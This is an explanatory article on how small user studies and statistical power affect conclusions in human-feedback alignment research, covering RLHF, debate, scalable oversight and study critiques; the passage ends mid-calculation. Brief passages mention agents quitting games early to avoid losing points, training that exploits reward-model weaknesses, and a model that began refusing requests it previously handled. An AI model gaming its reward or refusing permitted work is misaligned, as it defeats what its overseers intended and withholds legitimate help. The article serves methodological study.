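# How small user studies shape conclusions in human-feedback alignment research

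## User studies in human-feedback research

Human-feedback research is the branch of machine learning that uses people's judgments to define an AI system's goals. A programmer can write down the goal of winning at chess because the rules define a win. No such rule exists for a helpful answer or a well-cleaned table, and written substitutes tend to produce unintended behavior. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Researchers therefore ask people for feedback, and they test whether this works by running user studies, experiments in which recruited people use or judge a system. Many of these studies are small. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues found that the studies they surveyed generally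 relied on fewer than 20 labelers, the people paid to compare or rate a system's outputs.

### One turn of the loop

Preference learning means training a system from people's choices between behaviors or answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments of answers from many language models. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma." Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, because officeholders change. The person preferred the second answer.

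That preference becomes one row of data. From many such rows researchers train a reward model, a function that gives every answer a score and so predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The usual formula is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the score. An answer that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Training moves the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as they can.

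In the next stage of training, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human preferences, and Liu and colleagues explain that unrestrained training can exploit its weaknesses, so a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Researchers can then collect comparisons of the new answers and repeat the process.

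*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used human choices to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Contractors read one or two sentences about the task, then compared pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, spending three to five seconds on each choice. Each simulated robot task used 700 human choices, which take less than an hour at that pace. To allow for unreliable choices, the researchers assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance of either clip winning is at most 95%.

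Human feedback depends on people being able to tell which output is better. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, give the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which requires knowledge of both medicine and law. A layperson who approves an AI system's answer to that question may be rewarding a confident tone. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise systems that are more knowledgeable or capable than they are. In the malpractice case, a second system might point to the line in the medical record that contradicts the first one's answer, giving the layperson something small enough to check. Researchers can test whether such help works by using questions that experts have already answered, a design called sandwiching.

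### Three jobs, and what "n" counts in each

People do three jobs in this research, and papers report the number of people in each as n. They may supply training labels, as the contractors did for Christiano and colleagues. They may evaluate the finished system by judging whether its answers are better than an older version's. Or they may act as overseers, in which case the experiment measures their performance, such as whether people without medical training can spot wrong answers when given a particular kind of help.

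Language-processing research routinely uses crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms, for labeling and evaluation. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli, Fell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 703 papers that used crowdworkers, all from three leading conferences in the field between 2015 and 2020. Labeling made up 34% of the tasks and evaluation 43%. In the rest, workers wrote their own text, and the paper's classification has no category for workers who act as overseers.

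In studies that use labelers, n can mean the number of choices or the number of people who made them. Seven hundred choices from one person may be enough to teach a simulated robot to run, since nearly everyone agrees on what running looks like, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about what people want from a political answer. Sometimes there is also a count of trained models. In the user study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight participants rated clips of behavior and the researchers trained five reward models on each participant's ratings, so the forty models still reflect only eight people. Similarly, an evaluation in which three people rate a thousand answers gives a precise estimate of only those three people's preferences.

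In studies of human overseers, the number of people matters most, because the claim is about what people can do, and asking one person more questions reveals little about anyone else. The questions are also a sample, though. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a related trial, with 20 papers and 5 participants, on whether AI agents help researchers reproduce published results. The sample size is 20 for a claim about papers but only 5 for a claim about researchers. All five participants were also coauthors of the study, so they almost certainly knew what result the team hoped for.

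Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022) make a similar legal distinction in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. Under US research rules, a person is a human subject if researchers obtain and analyze information about that person. Labels come from the labeler but are about a text or a video, so Kaushik and colleagues class labelers as extra research staff. They point out that researchers often label small datasets themselves, that nobody thinks they are then experimenting on themselves, and that the task is the same when a crowdworker does it. An overseer, by contrast, is a human subject, since the data are about how well that person judges. Labelers can also become human subjects after their work is released, as when one team used other researchers' datasets to train a model to identify which anonymous worker had written each item.

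Evidence about how well people do one judging task does not carry over to another. Christiano and colleagues showed that an algorithm could learn simulated tasks from contractors' quick choices between video clips. Their study does not show whether people judge well when the answer is hard to check, and adding more clips would not change that.

### Enough data, and the right setting

A study has statistical validity when its numbers support its claim. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a study can lack this validity if it indicates an effect that does not exist, misses one that does, or estimates an effect's size too loosely to rely on. Ecological validity is how closely a study's people, task, stakes and duration resemble the setting where its result is applied. The guidelines treat ecological validity as part of external validity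 and list short artificial tasks and convenience samples among the threats to it.

A study can have a large sample and still reveal little about the people it is meant to inform, as a hypothetical example shows. A company wants to know whether pharmacists will catch mistakes in an AI system's dosage advice. It recruits 2,000 people online and shows each of them six pieces of advice, half of them wrong. The software highlights doubtful figures for a random half of the participants, who catch 70% of the errors, compared with 61% for the others. With a thousand people in each group, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the participants was a pharmacist, real advice is not wrong half the time, and each session lasted only ten minutes. The company has learned a good deal about how online volunteers perform, but very little about how well a busy pharmacist would catch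 errors after months of using the system.

The sample a user study needs depends on its purpose. *Don't blame me* (2026), which studied moral responsibility in human oversight, calculated beforehand that it needed 271 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and analyzed data from 274. Participants watched a video in which a simulated drone got into trouble, then saw a list of six possible actions. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors for three months while they reviewed a conversational AI system's exchanges with students. It had enough tutors to identify which parts of the job troubled them most, but too few for statistical analysis or for estimating how common those troubles are.

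The terms "novice" and "expert" always need a qualifier, because a person can know the subject matter, know machine learning, or have practice at labeling, and these seldom go together. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ten "expert users", meaning people with at least a year's experience with reinforcement learning, who would be novices in a medical study. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared seven non-experts with one expert, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from that one person's habits. Irving and Askell write that knowing a field may be quite different from being good at judging arguments about it.

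Duration matters partly because of the novelty effect, a change in behavior or liking that comes from a system being new and fades with use. The system is still new to participants at the end of a ten-minute study, so researchers can't tell a lasting benefit from a temporary one.

The realism of scalable oversight studies is also harder to judge than that of chatbot studies, which can be compared with the way people use chatbots. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so oversight studies can only be compared with a forecast of how such protocols will be used.

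### The case Irving and Askell made

Irving and Askell made the argument for putting people at the center of these experiments in February 2019, when both were at OpenAI. If developers align AI systems by asking people what they want, success depends on both the learning algorithm and the quality of the answers. Machine-learning researchers were working on the algorithm. The answers come from people with limited knowledge and many known biases, and experiments are needed to learn how those biases interact with a given training method. At the time, researchers tested alignment methods mostly on video games and simple simulated worlds, where problems with people's answers might never show up.

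Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people take the place of the AI systems. In debate, one of the methods they hoped to test, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. No AI system in 2019 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so people would play the debaters as well. The experiment would show whether honesty is the winning strategy for a given task and judge. Irving and Askell suspected there was a threshold, though they presented this as an intuition. A judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief would reach better answers through debate than alone, while a judge who welcomes flattering falsehoods would do worse. They did not know on which side of the threshold most people fall.

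Irving and Askell asked social scientists to find out how well people judge without training, whether researchers can pick out or train better judges, whether skill carries over from one subject to another, and whether teams do better than individuals. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied their paper, said the company would hire social scientists to work on this full time. Irving and Askell could not rule out that aligning a very advanced system would take the labor of "thousands to tens of thousands of people", but they did not set that number as the sample size for a single experiment.

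Irving and Askell had tried a few debates themselves. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not treat this as a result because small changes to the rules could ruin the game. For example, if the judge could demand a rapid list of details, a human liar would struggle to invent them. In a debate between computer scientists, the only judge was a layperson who misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and this decided the outcome.

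Their main worry was that experiments would approve a method that fails in practice. Human debaters may simply be bad at lying, and honesty would then win for a reason that does not apply to a trained AI system. Recruiting ten times as many judges would not help with that. They also pointed out that alignment researchers, unlike most social scientists, can train their judges or drop the poor ones. That weakens the complaint that participants in these studies are unlike the general public, because the relevant comparison is with the people who would judge in practice. Language models can now argue both sides of a debate, which removes the need for human debaters, but researchers still need to study human judges.

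### Why the studies stay small

Participant pay is a weaker explanation for small user studies than one might expect. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) estimates that paying 750 crowd participants $12 to $15 each for an hour would cost $9,000 to $11,250. An ordinary research grant could cover that, so pay doesn't justify limiting a crowd study to a dozen people. Long studies and those that need skilled participants cost much more. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, published one organizer's account of a trial in which 153 novices did laboratory biology for eight weeks, some with AI help and some with only the internet. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 a participant, and occupied four people for more than a year. Even so, the organizer thinks money is less scarce than staff who can run such a trial.

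Professionals are expensive to recruit, so researchers sometimes study substitutes. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of trials that measure how AI access changes human performance. One had studied legal work with law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. The trials the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants and ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000. These trials did not test alignment methods, but anyone who wants professionals to supervise an AI system has to recruit from the same expensive pool.

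Ethics review adds time, especially to studies of overseers. Kaushik and colleagues argue that much labeling needs no review, and only 14 of the 703 papers that Shmueli and colleagues examined mention any. But a study of how well people judge does need review, and researchers cannot declare their own work exempt. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) puts the total time for review, experiments and interpretation at weeks to months.

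The model may also change while a user study is under way. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed found that a model had begun refusing requests it used to carry out, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers can easily rerun a benchmark on a newer model, but to repeat a user study they need new participants. They can avoid recruiting people by using a simulated teacher, a program that supplies preference labels from a known reward function. Its labels are free of the errors people make when they are tired or misread the instructions, so it is useful for comparing algorithms but not for learning how people behave. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-learning algorithms from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than their own authors.

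Before relying on a user study, a reader needs to know how many people took part, who they were, how long they participated, and how close the task was to real use. In the biology trial, 153 novices did real laboratory work over eight weeks, but the work covered only some of the steps a dangerous project would require.

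## How many people and judgments a study needs

The number of people a study needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. Suppose 12 people try two versions of an AI assistant and 9 of them (75%) prefer the new one. A different 12 people would probably have produced a different percentage. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. Here it runs from about 47% to 91%, so the result is consistent with both no preference and a nearly unanimous one. If 90 of 120 people (also 75%) had preferred the new version, the interval would have run from about 67% to 82%.

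Increasing the number of people tenfold narrowed the interval to only about a third of its width. In *Schools of Thought on Sample Sizes in UX Research*, Sauro and Lewis give the general rule that halving the margin of error takes roughly four times the sample. Each extra participant therefore helps a small study a lot, while a large study has to add hundreds of people for a visible improvement.

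### Effect size and power

Many studies compare average scores instead of counting preferences. Researchers usually express the difference as an effect size, and the most common one is Cohen's d:

$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the two averages}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. If overseers catch 65% of an AI system's errors on their own and 70% with a new tool, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference is half a standard deviation, so d is 0.5. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even with a medium effect, a randomly chosen person with the tool would outscore a randomly chosen person without it only about 64% of the time. At d = 0.2 that falls to about 56%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

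A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means missing one real effect in five. The table gives the sample size needed for 80% power.

| Effect size (d) | Two separate groups, people in each | Same people under both conditions, total |
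|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 26 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 34 |
| 0.2 | about 390 | about 200 |

A study with two groups of 20 can detect an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. In the error-catching example, that is a gain of nine points, and a study of this size would usually miss a gain of five. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

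The numbers in the right-hand column are smaller because each person works under both conditions, so differences in general ability between people don't affect the comparison. In that design, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so the two columns are directly comparable only when the correlation between people's two scores is 0.5. People may also do better the second time just because they have already done the task once, so researchers have to vary the order of the conditions.

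### Why small studies exaggerate

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates statistical power with a population in which 65% of people prefer chatbot B to chatbot A. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant preference for B, while a study of 25 people has about a 30% chance.

Every 25-person study that detects B's lead also overstates it. At that size, a result is significant only if at least 18 people (72%) choose B, but true support is 65%. The average significant result puts support at about 76%, so a true lead of 15 points over an even split appears as 26. With 100 people, 61 choices for B are enough, and the average significant result is only a point or two too high.

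This can happen without any cheating. It is enough that researchers write up only the studies that worked, or that readers remember only those. If the true effect is very small, some of the successes will even point the wrong way. For example, if only 52% of people prefer B, about one in 21 studies of 25 people would reach significance, and more than a quarter of those would favor A.

Finding an effect with only a dozen participants seems to be a reason to doubt that the effect is large, since a study that small could only have reported a large effect or none. Card and colleagues add that a significant result is no evidence that the study had high power, and they advise against calculating power afterwards from the effect the study found.

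It is a mistake to read a non-significant result as proof that two systems are equally good. About 70% of studies with 25 people would fail to detect a preference that nearly two thirds of the population holds. To support a claim of equality, researchers have to decide which differences are too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. If the range is 45% to 55%, they need nearly 400 people, even when the sample splits exactly in half.

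Even a careful study's null result leaves some questions open. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested methods meant to help language models infer what people think and feel. A hundred participants each discussed a personal problem, such as a breakup, with several versions of a model and ranked the replies. Half used versions of GPT-4o and half used versions of Llama. The researchers calculated that 37 people in the GPT-4o group and 30 in the Llama group would be enough to detect weak agreement about which version was best, defined as 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 50 people in each group, they measured agreement of 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama.

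The near-zero score is good evidence against a preference that most users share. It is weaker evidence that the versions are equally good for any given person, because the scale measures agreement. If half the participants strongly preferred one version and half the other, the score would also be near zero. Participants did disagree in their comments, with some wanting empathy before advice and others wanting a short list of things to do.

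### Many judgments from few people

So far each person has contributed one choice or one score, but people in human-feedback research usually contribute dozens. Suppose 40 people each make 50 choices between an old and a new chatbot, for 2,000 judgments in total. Someone who likes brief answers will tend to keep choosing the briefer chatbot, so their fiftieth choice adds less information than a first choice from someone new.

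The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one person's judgments are. At 0, two choices by the same person are no more alike than choices by two strangers. At 1, everyone repeats the same choice every time. If each person makes m judgments, the variance of the overall average grows by a factor called the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Even when ρ is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Dividing 2,000 by 3.45 gives an effective sample size of about 580, the number of independent judgments that would be equally precise. Near an even split, the margin of error is about 4 points, rather than the 2 points for 2,000 independent judgments.

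Collecting more judgments from the same people adds less and less information. If the 40 people made 100 choices each, the effective sample size would rise from 580 to about 670. Collecting the same 4,000 judgments from 80 people would raise it to about 1,160. With 40 people, the effective sample size can never exceed 800, the number of people divided by ρ, however many choices each person makes.

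In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to compare personalized and generic replies from an assistant in ten everyday situations each. People chose the personalized reply 62% of the time. Many analyses would treat these as 340 independent choices, giving an interval of about 57% to 67%. Xuan and colleagues instead count people as the independent units, and they calculate that they would need about 32 people to detect a preference of around 74%. Because 62% is well below 74%, they call their result descriptive.

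Treating the 34 people as 34 single choices gives an interval of about 46% to 78%, which is probably too wide, because the average of ten choices measures a person's preference more precisely than one choice does. The right number of independent choices lies between 34 and 340 and depends on how much people differ. If ρ were 0.2, the 340 choices would be equivalent to about 120 independent ones, and the interval would be about 53% to 71%. An easy way to account for this is to calculate each person's own percentage and base the interval on the spread of those percentages.

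### People and items together

When every participant rates every item, such as an answer or a video clip, the variance of the overall average has three parts:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{PI}$$

P is the number of people and I is the number of items. The first term comes from differences between people, since some raters are stricter than others. The second comes from differences between items, and the third from everything else, including moments when a rater isn't paying attention.

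The next table uses an example with ratings on a 100-point scale and standard deviations of 10 points between people, 15 between items and 20 for the remaining variation. It shows the standard error of the average, which is the square root of the variance. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average.

| People | Items each | Total ratings | Standard error (points) |
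|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2.1 |

Having five people rate ten times as many items barely improves the estimate. The first term stays at 100/5 = 20 however many items they rate, so the standard error can't fall below √20, or about 4.5 points. Likewise, the fifty people in the third row can't make up for having only ten items. The formula assumes that the people and items are random draws from the populations of interest.

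When the same people rate two systems, each rater's general strictness affects both scores equally and cancels out. The number of people and judgments needed then depends on how much people disagree about which system is better and how much the systems' relative quality varies from item to item.

To estimate a study's statistical power, Card and colleagues assume a true difference and realistic amounts of variation, simulate thousands of studies, run the planned statistical test on each, and count how often it detects the difference. Their simulation of human ratings needs seven assumptions, including how much raters vary in general and in their opinion of the new system. Treating all raters as identical would overstate a study's power.

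To check common practice, Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons between a new system and its best rival from 41 papers at a leading language-processing conference in 2019. Of these experiments, 69% had people rate 100 items or fewer, and 57% collected three ratings per item. The most common number of different raters was also three. With the variation typical of the datasets they examined, a study with three raters and 100 items has adequate power only if the new system is better by at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even when raters and items vary less, detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes ten or more ratings of each of the 100 items.

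Card and colleagues estimated variation from the few large public datasets available to them, so their exact thresholds may not fit every task. They also checked whether larger studies reported smaller effects, which would suggest that researchers publish small studies only when the result is good. They found a trend in that direction, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Their survey covers how researchers rated text systems in 2019, before the current generation of chatbots, so it does not describe current practice. The gaps in reporting are perhaps a more serious problem than the low power. In 28% of the experiments, Card and colleagues could not find out how many people had done the rating, and without that number nobody can calculate the precision of the result.

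### The price of detecting a small preference

A more recent paper puts a price on comparisons between modern language models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, considers a test in which people see answers from two models and pick the better one, leaving out ties. The preference margin δ is the winning model's share of the votes minus one half, so a 56–44 split has a margin of 0.06. For 90% power, the number of judgments needed is about

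$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

Detecting a 75–25 split takes about 42 judgments, and detecting a 60–40 split takes about 263. A 56–44 split requires 731, and a 52–48 split requires nearly 6,600. Aiming for 80% power would reduce each number by about a quarter.

Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and from MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions. The Arena data included 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each. Six of these pairs had a margin of 0.10 or less and typically needed about 500 votes each. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were that close, and they typically needed nearly 1,900 votes each. Votes were also close in 41% of comparisons of AI-written code and 14% of comparisons of generated images.

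Lee's abstract describes most comparisons as having small margins, but in the median Arena pair the winner took 82% of the votes, and 26 judgments would have been enough to detect that. Lee suggests this is partly because pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes and so were more likely to enter the analysis. Close pairs need many more judgments, and they probably matter most to developers, who often want to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

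Lee also argues that a curated set of questions makes differences easier to detect. For model pairs that appear in both datasets, results varied about 1.5 times as much between questions in the Arena as in MT-Bench. But the margins don't obviously support the claim, because the median margin was slightly smaller in MT-Bench (0.285, against 0.321 in the Arena) and a slightly larger share of its contests were close. This comparison is also based on few pairs, 15 in one dataset and 34 in the other.

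Lee also examined how to divide a limited number of judgments among types of question. If every type is about equally informative about which model is better, no method does much better than dividing the judgments in proportion to how common each type is. A two-stage design, which tries all the types briefly and then concentrates on the most informative, helps only if a few types account for most of the difference between the models. Lee found that this was seldom the case in either dataset.

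All these budgets assume independent judgments, and Lee calls them best-case figures. Lee found practically no correlation between votes on the same question, but Arena visitors seldom ask the same question twice, so there was little to find. The check also did not cover correlation between votes by the same person, which matters a great deal when a study relies on a small panel. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.05, a panel of 100 people would have to make 11 judgments each, or 1,100 in all, to match 731 independent judgments. A panel of 40 would need about 200 each, or more than 8,000 in all, and a panel of 36 could not match them with any number of judgments.

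Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin between the models, and from that the number of judgments the study needs. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a 56% win rate, which implies the study needs 731. But the pilot's margin of error is about 14 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be 70%, which would take only 66 judgments, or below 50%, which would mean the other model is ahead. A pilot of this size can identify an easy comparison, but it gives a poor estimate of how many judgments a close one will need.

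### Borrowed standards

Every calculation of this kind has the same difficulty, since researchers must guess the size of the effect before they measure it. *ConSearcher* (2026) is a study in which 27 university participants used three versions of a tool for searching online communities. The paper justifies that number with a power calculation that required at least 20 people, assuming a "medium effect" of 0.30 and the power-analysis software's default correlation between a person's scores. The 0.30 is a value of Cohen's f, an effect-size measure suited to comparing three or more conditions, but the conventional medium value of f is 0.25. Using 0.25 would have raised the requirement to about 28 people, one more than the study had.

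*Sample size calculations*, an article in the medical journal *Open Heart*, argues that sample size formulas give an illusion of precision. It proposes that researchers who lack good data on the likely effect should adopt norms based on large numbers of earlier studies of the same type. Whether that is a good idea depends on how the earlier researchers chose their samples.

*Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI* (Caine, 2016) covers all 465 papers and notes from the 2014 CHI conference, the leading conference for research on how people use computers. Of the 606 user studies in them, 560 reported a sample size. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000, with a median of 18, and the most common was 12. Seventy percent of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. After Caine removed extreme cases, the median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote studies.

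In-person experiments in which each person tries two conditions averaged 17 people. That is adequate for detecting a large effect (0.8 by Cohen's convention), with power of about 0.87, but gives only about an even chance of detecting a medium one (0.5), with power of 0.49. Caine mistakenly gives 0.49 as the power for a large effect, in an example supporting the conclusion that many of these experiments were too small to find even large effects. Experiments with separate groups had less power. They averaged 26 people in person, and two groups of 13 have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.8.

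Caine collected these numbers partly to help researchers plan, but warned against using them alone. If earlier researchers stopped at 12 people because they ran out of money or time, anyone who copies them accepts the same limit without having the same reason. Researchers still cite such norms to justify their samples. In a study of magnifying text on screens, *Quantifying the Cost of Manual Navigation* (2026) justifies a sample of 24 by saying that it "meets SIGCHI standards", after the association that runs the conference. Gong and colleagues cite Caine for a median of 20 and a 75th percentile of 46, to show that their own sample was larger than usual. Caine's paper gives a median of 18, and 46 is its count of user studies that reported no sample size. The error does not affect Gong and colleagues' results, and their power analysis was a better argument for their sample size.

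### When a few people are enough

Caine also defends small samples. Each extra participant adds some information, but less than the one before, so no particular number makes a study valid. Reviewers often reject work because the sample is "too small", but that objection makes sense only in relation to a particular claim. Caine adds that research on a new technology often has to start small, and that small studies can yield more knowledge for the money.

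The best-known sample-size calculation is for studies that look for problems. If a problem affects a proportion q of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Five participants have an 83% chance of revealing a problem that affects 30% of people, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects 10%. With 20 participants, the chance of revealing the rarer problem rises to 88%. Sauro and Lewis likewise consider five users enough for problems that affect more than about 30% of people and recommend 20 or more for those that affect 10% or less.

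The calculation justifies a claim that a problem exists but gives only weak support to a claim that none does. If 12 people use a system without trouble, a fault that affects 22% of users could still exist, because about one in twenty groups of 12 would not encounter it. This is a serious limit for safety research, where the failures of greatest concern may be rare.

A study needs even fewer people to prove that something can happen. If one person teaches a simulated robot a new movement through feedback, that proves the method can work. Likewise, a single layperson believed the liar in one of Irving and Askell's trial debates, which proved that a debate can fail in that way. Neither case shows how often the same thing would happen with other people.

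Small samples can also show that a large effect is real. Suppose nine out of ten people pass a test with an AI system's help, and two out of ten pass without it. If the help made no difference, a gap that wide would occur in only about one in 180 such studies. The size of the benefit is still uncertain, with an interval from about 27 to 86 percentage points. A study this small could reasonably be enough to tell whether the help works at all, but deciding whether it is worth its cost would require more people.

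Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues (2023), in *How to do human evaluation*, distinguish between exploratory questions, which generate ideas to test later, and confirmatory questions, which test a specific assumption. Small studies suit exploratory questions, provided researchers describe the results as exploratory. For example, *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (2026) used a survey of 30 people and a seven-person town hall to find concerns that should shape the design of a proposed AI tool for assessing wildfire risk in Los Angeles County. It does not claim to represent the county's residents.

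Small studies can support a confirmatory claim about a modest effect only if somebody combines their results. Several studies of 20 people can together give a precise estimate, as long as the unsuccessful ones are also available. Researchers who study how people use computers seldom combine studies this way. Kay, Nelson and Hekler (2016), in *Researcher-Centered Design of Statistics*, searched the field's main digital library for analyses that pool earlier results and found 56, only three of them from the CHI conference.

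## Preference learning for robots and simulated control

Christiano and colleagues gave preference learning its standard modern form in 2017. They state who taught which behavior, but not how many people supplied the preferences. In their acknowledgements they name four contractors and thank "other contractors", so there were probably at least six.

| Behavior | Who judged the clips | Judgments per behavior |
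|---|---|---|
| Six simulated robot tasks | Contractors | 700 |
| Two simulated robot tasks (Reacher and Cheetah) | One of the researchers | 700 |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 |
| Backflip | The researchers | 900 |
| Moving forward on one leg | The researchers | 800 |
| Driving level with other cars | The researchers | About 1,300 |

A researcher took over two of the robot tasks because time was short. The researchers also taught all three behaviors in the bottom rows. These behaviors matter most to the paper's argument because nobody had written a reward function for them. The abstract says that the preferences came from non-experts and that complex new behaviors took about an hour of human time, but for these three behaviors the researchers spent that hour themselves.

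Christiano and colleagues concluded that, on the standard tasks, human feedback was usually only slightly less effective than labels computed from the true reward. On the robot tasks, it was between half as efficient and equally efficient. On the Atari games, it often did about as well as 40% fewer computed labels would have. In Qbert, however, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

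For each of these fifteen tasks, the researchers trained only one agent on human feedback, but they averaged the results of the comparison agents over five runs for robot tasks and three for Atari. Training involves a lot of luck, so a single run isn't enough to tell whether a good or bad result came from the people giving feedback, the task or chance. Progress on one robot task was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labeling schedule, and there is no second run to show what would have happened otherwise. The overall pattern is fairly convincing even though no single task's result is.

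The contractors also followed set criteria rather than their own tastes. For a one-legged hopping robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot moved farther to the right, and to break ties by its height. For a four-legged robot, the instructions gave priority to standing upright, and the agent trained on people's choices clearly outperformed the one trained on computed labels. The researchers credit that instruction for the result, so some of the contractors' apparent skill as teachers came from whoever wrote the instructions.

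With rules this explicit, a handful of labelers could teach the system most of the standard tasks. The researchers put the cost of about 5,000 labels at $36, at the US minimum wage. With so few labelers and one run per task, they could not measure how much results vary from teacher to teacher. They also did not test whether someone who had not built the system could teach it a backflip.

### Outside participants in about half the papers

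Many later papers had no outside participants. In the review mentioned earlier, from *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), fewer than half of 45 preference-learning studies had them. The review excluded research on large language models, purely theoretical work and papers available only as preprints.

A recount of their list gives 22 entries with outside participants and 23 without. One paper appears in both groups, so there are 44 papers, and half of them or slightly fewer had outside participants. Of the 22 entries, 18 give the number of participants. The median is 19 and the range is 4 to 143, with 11 of the 18 at 20 or fewer. The 2017 paper is one of the four entries without a number.

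If 19 people each try two methods, the study has 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. A typical study in this field can therefore find a clear improvement but will often miss a modest one. Participant selection and reporting are separate problems. Muslimani and Taylor found that only 41% of the studies with outside participants included any non-experts, and that none described its participants' backgrounds adequately.

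### A null result from twelve people

Muslimani and Taylor ran their own user study and reported who took part. Their method is meant to reduce the number of questions people have to answer. It records an agent moving at random, labels everything it did with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward model on those labels before asking anyone for a preference. People then don't have to spend time teaching the model that random movement is bad. In 36 comparisons with simulated teachers, adding this step significantly improved existing algorithms 23 times and never significantly harmed them.

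Sixteen people then taught agents in person. Seven worked on swinging up a pendulum and twelve on balancing a pole hinged to a moving cart, including three who did both. Each person trained one agent with the new method and one with PEBBLE, an established algorithm, which makes this a within-subjects design, although the paper calls it between-subjects. On each task, the new method was significantly better on at least one of two measures: the agent's final performance and a learning score that also rewards fast progress.

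Muslimani and Taylor chose the pendulum and cart-pole tasks for their user study because these need few preferences, 40 for the pendulum and 48 for the cart-pole. In the simulated tests, teaching a robot arm to use a hammer took a budget of 7,500 preferences. Muslimani and Taylor suggest that their simulated results can carry over to human teachers, but the people in their study worked only on the easy tasks.

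Muslimani and Taylor also checked whether the method worked equally well for different kinds of people. On the cart-pole task, agents taught by men had an average learning score of 11,770, 35% higher than the 8,720 for agents taught by women (p = 0.085). Comparisons by age, education and computing background were not significant either, and they concluded that the method can be effective "irrespective of demographic background".

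Twelve people can't support that conclusion. Muslimani and Taylor do not give the number of men and women among the twelve, but an even split would have given the test its best chance. For 80% power with two groups of six, the true gap has to be about 3.1 times its standard error. That standard error is √(2/6), or 0.58 standard deviations, so

$$d \approx 3.1 \times 0.58 \approx 1.8$$

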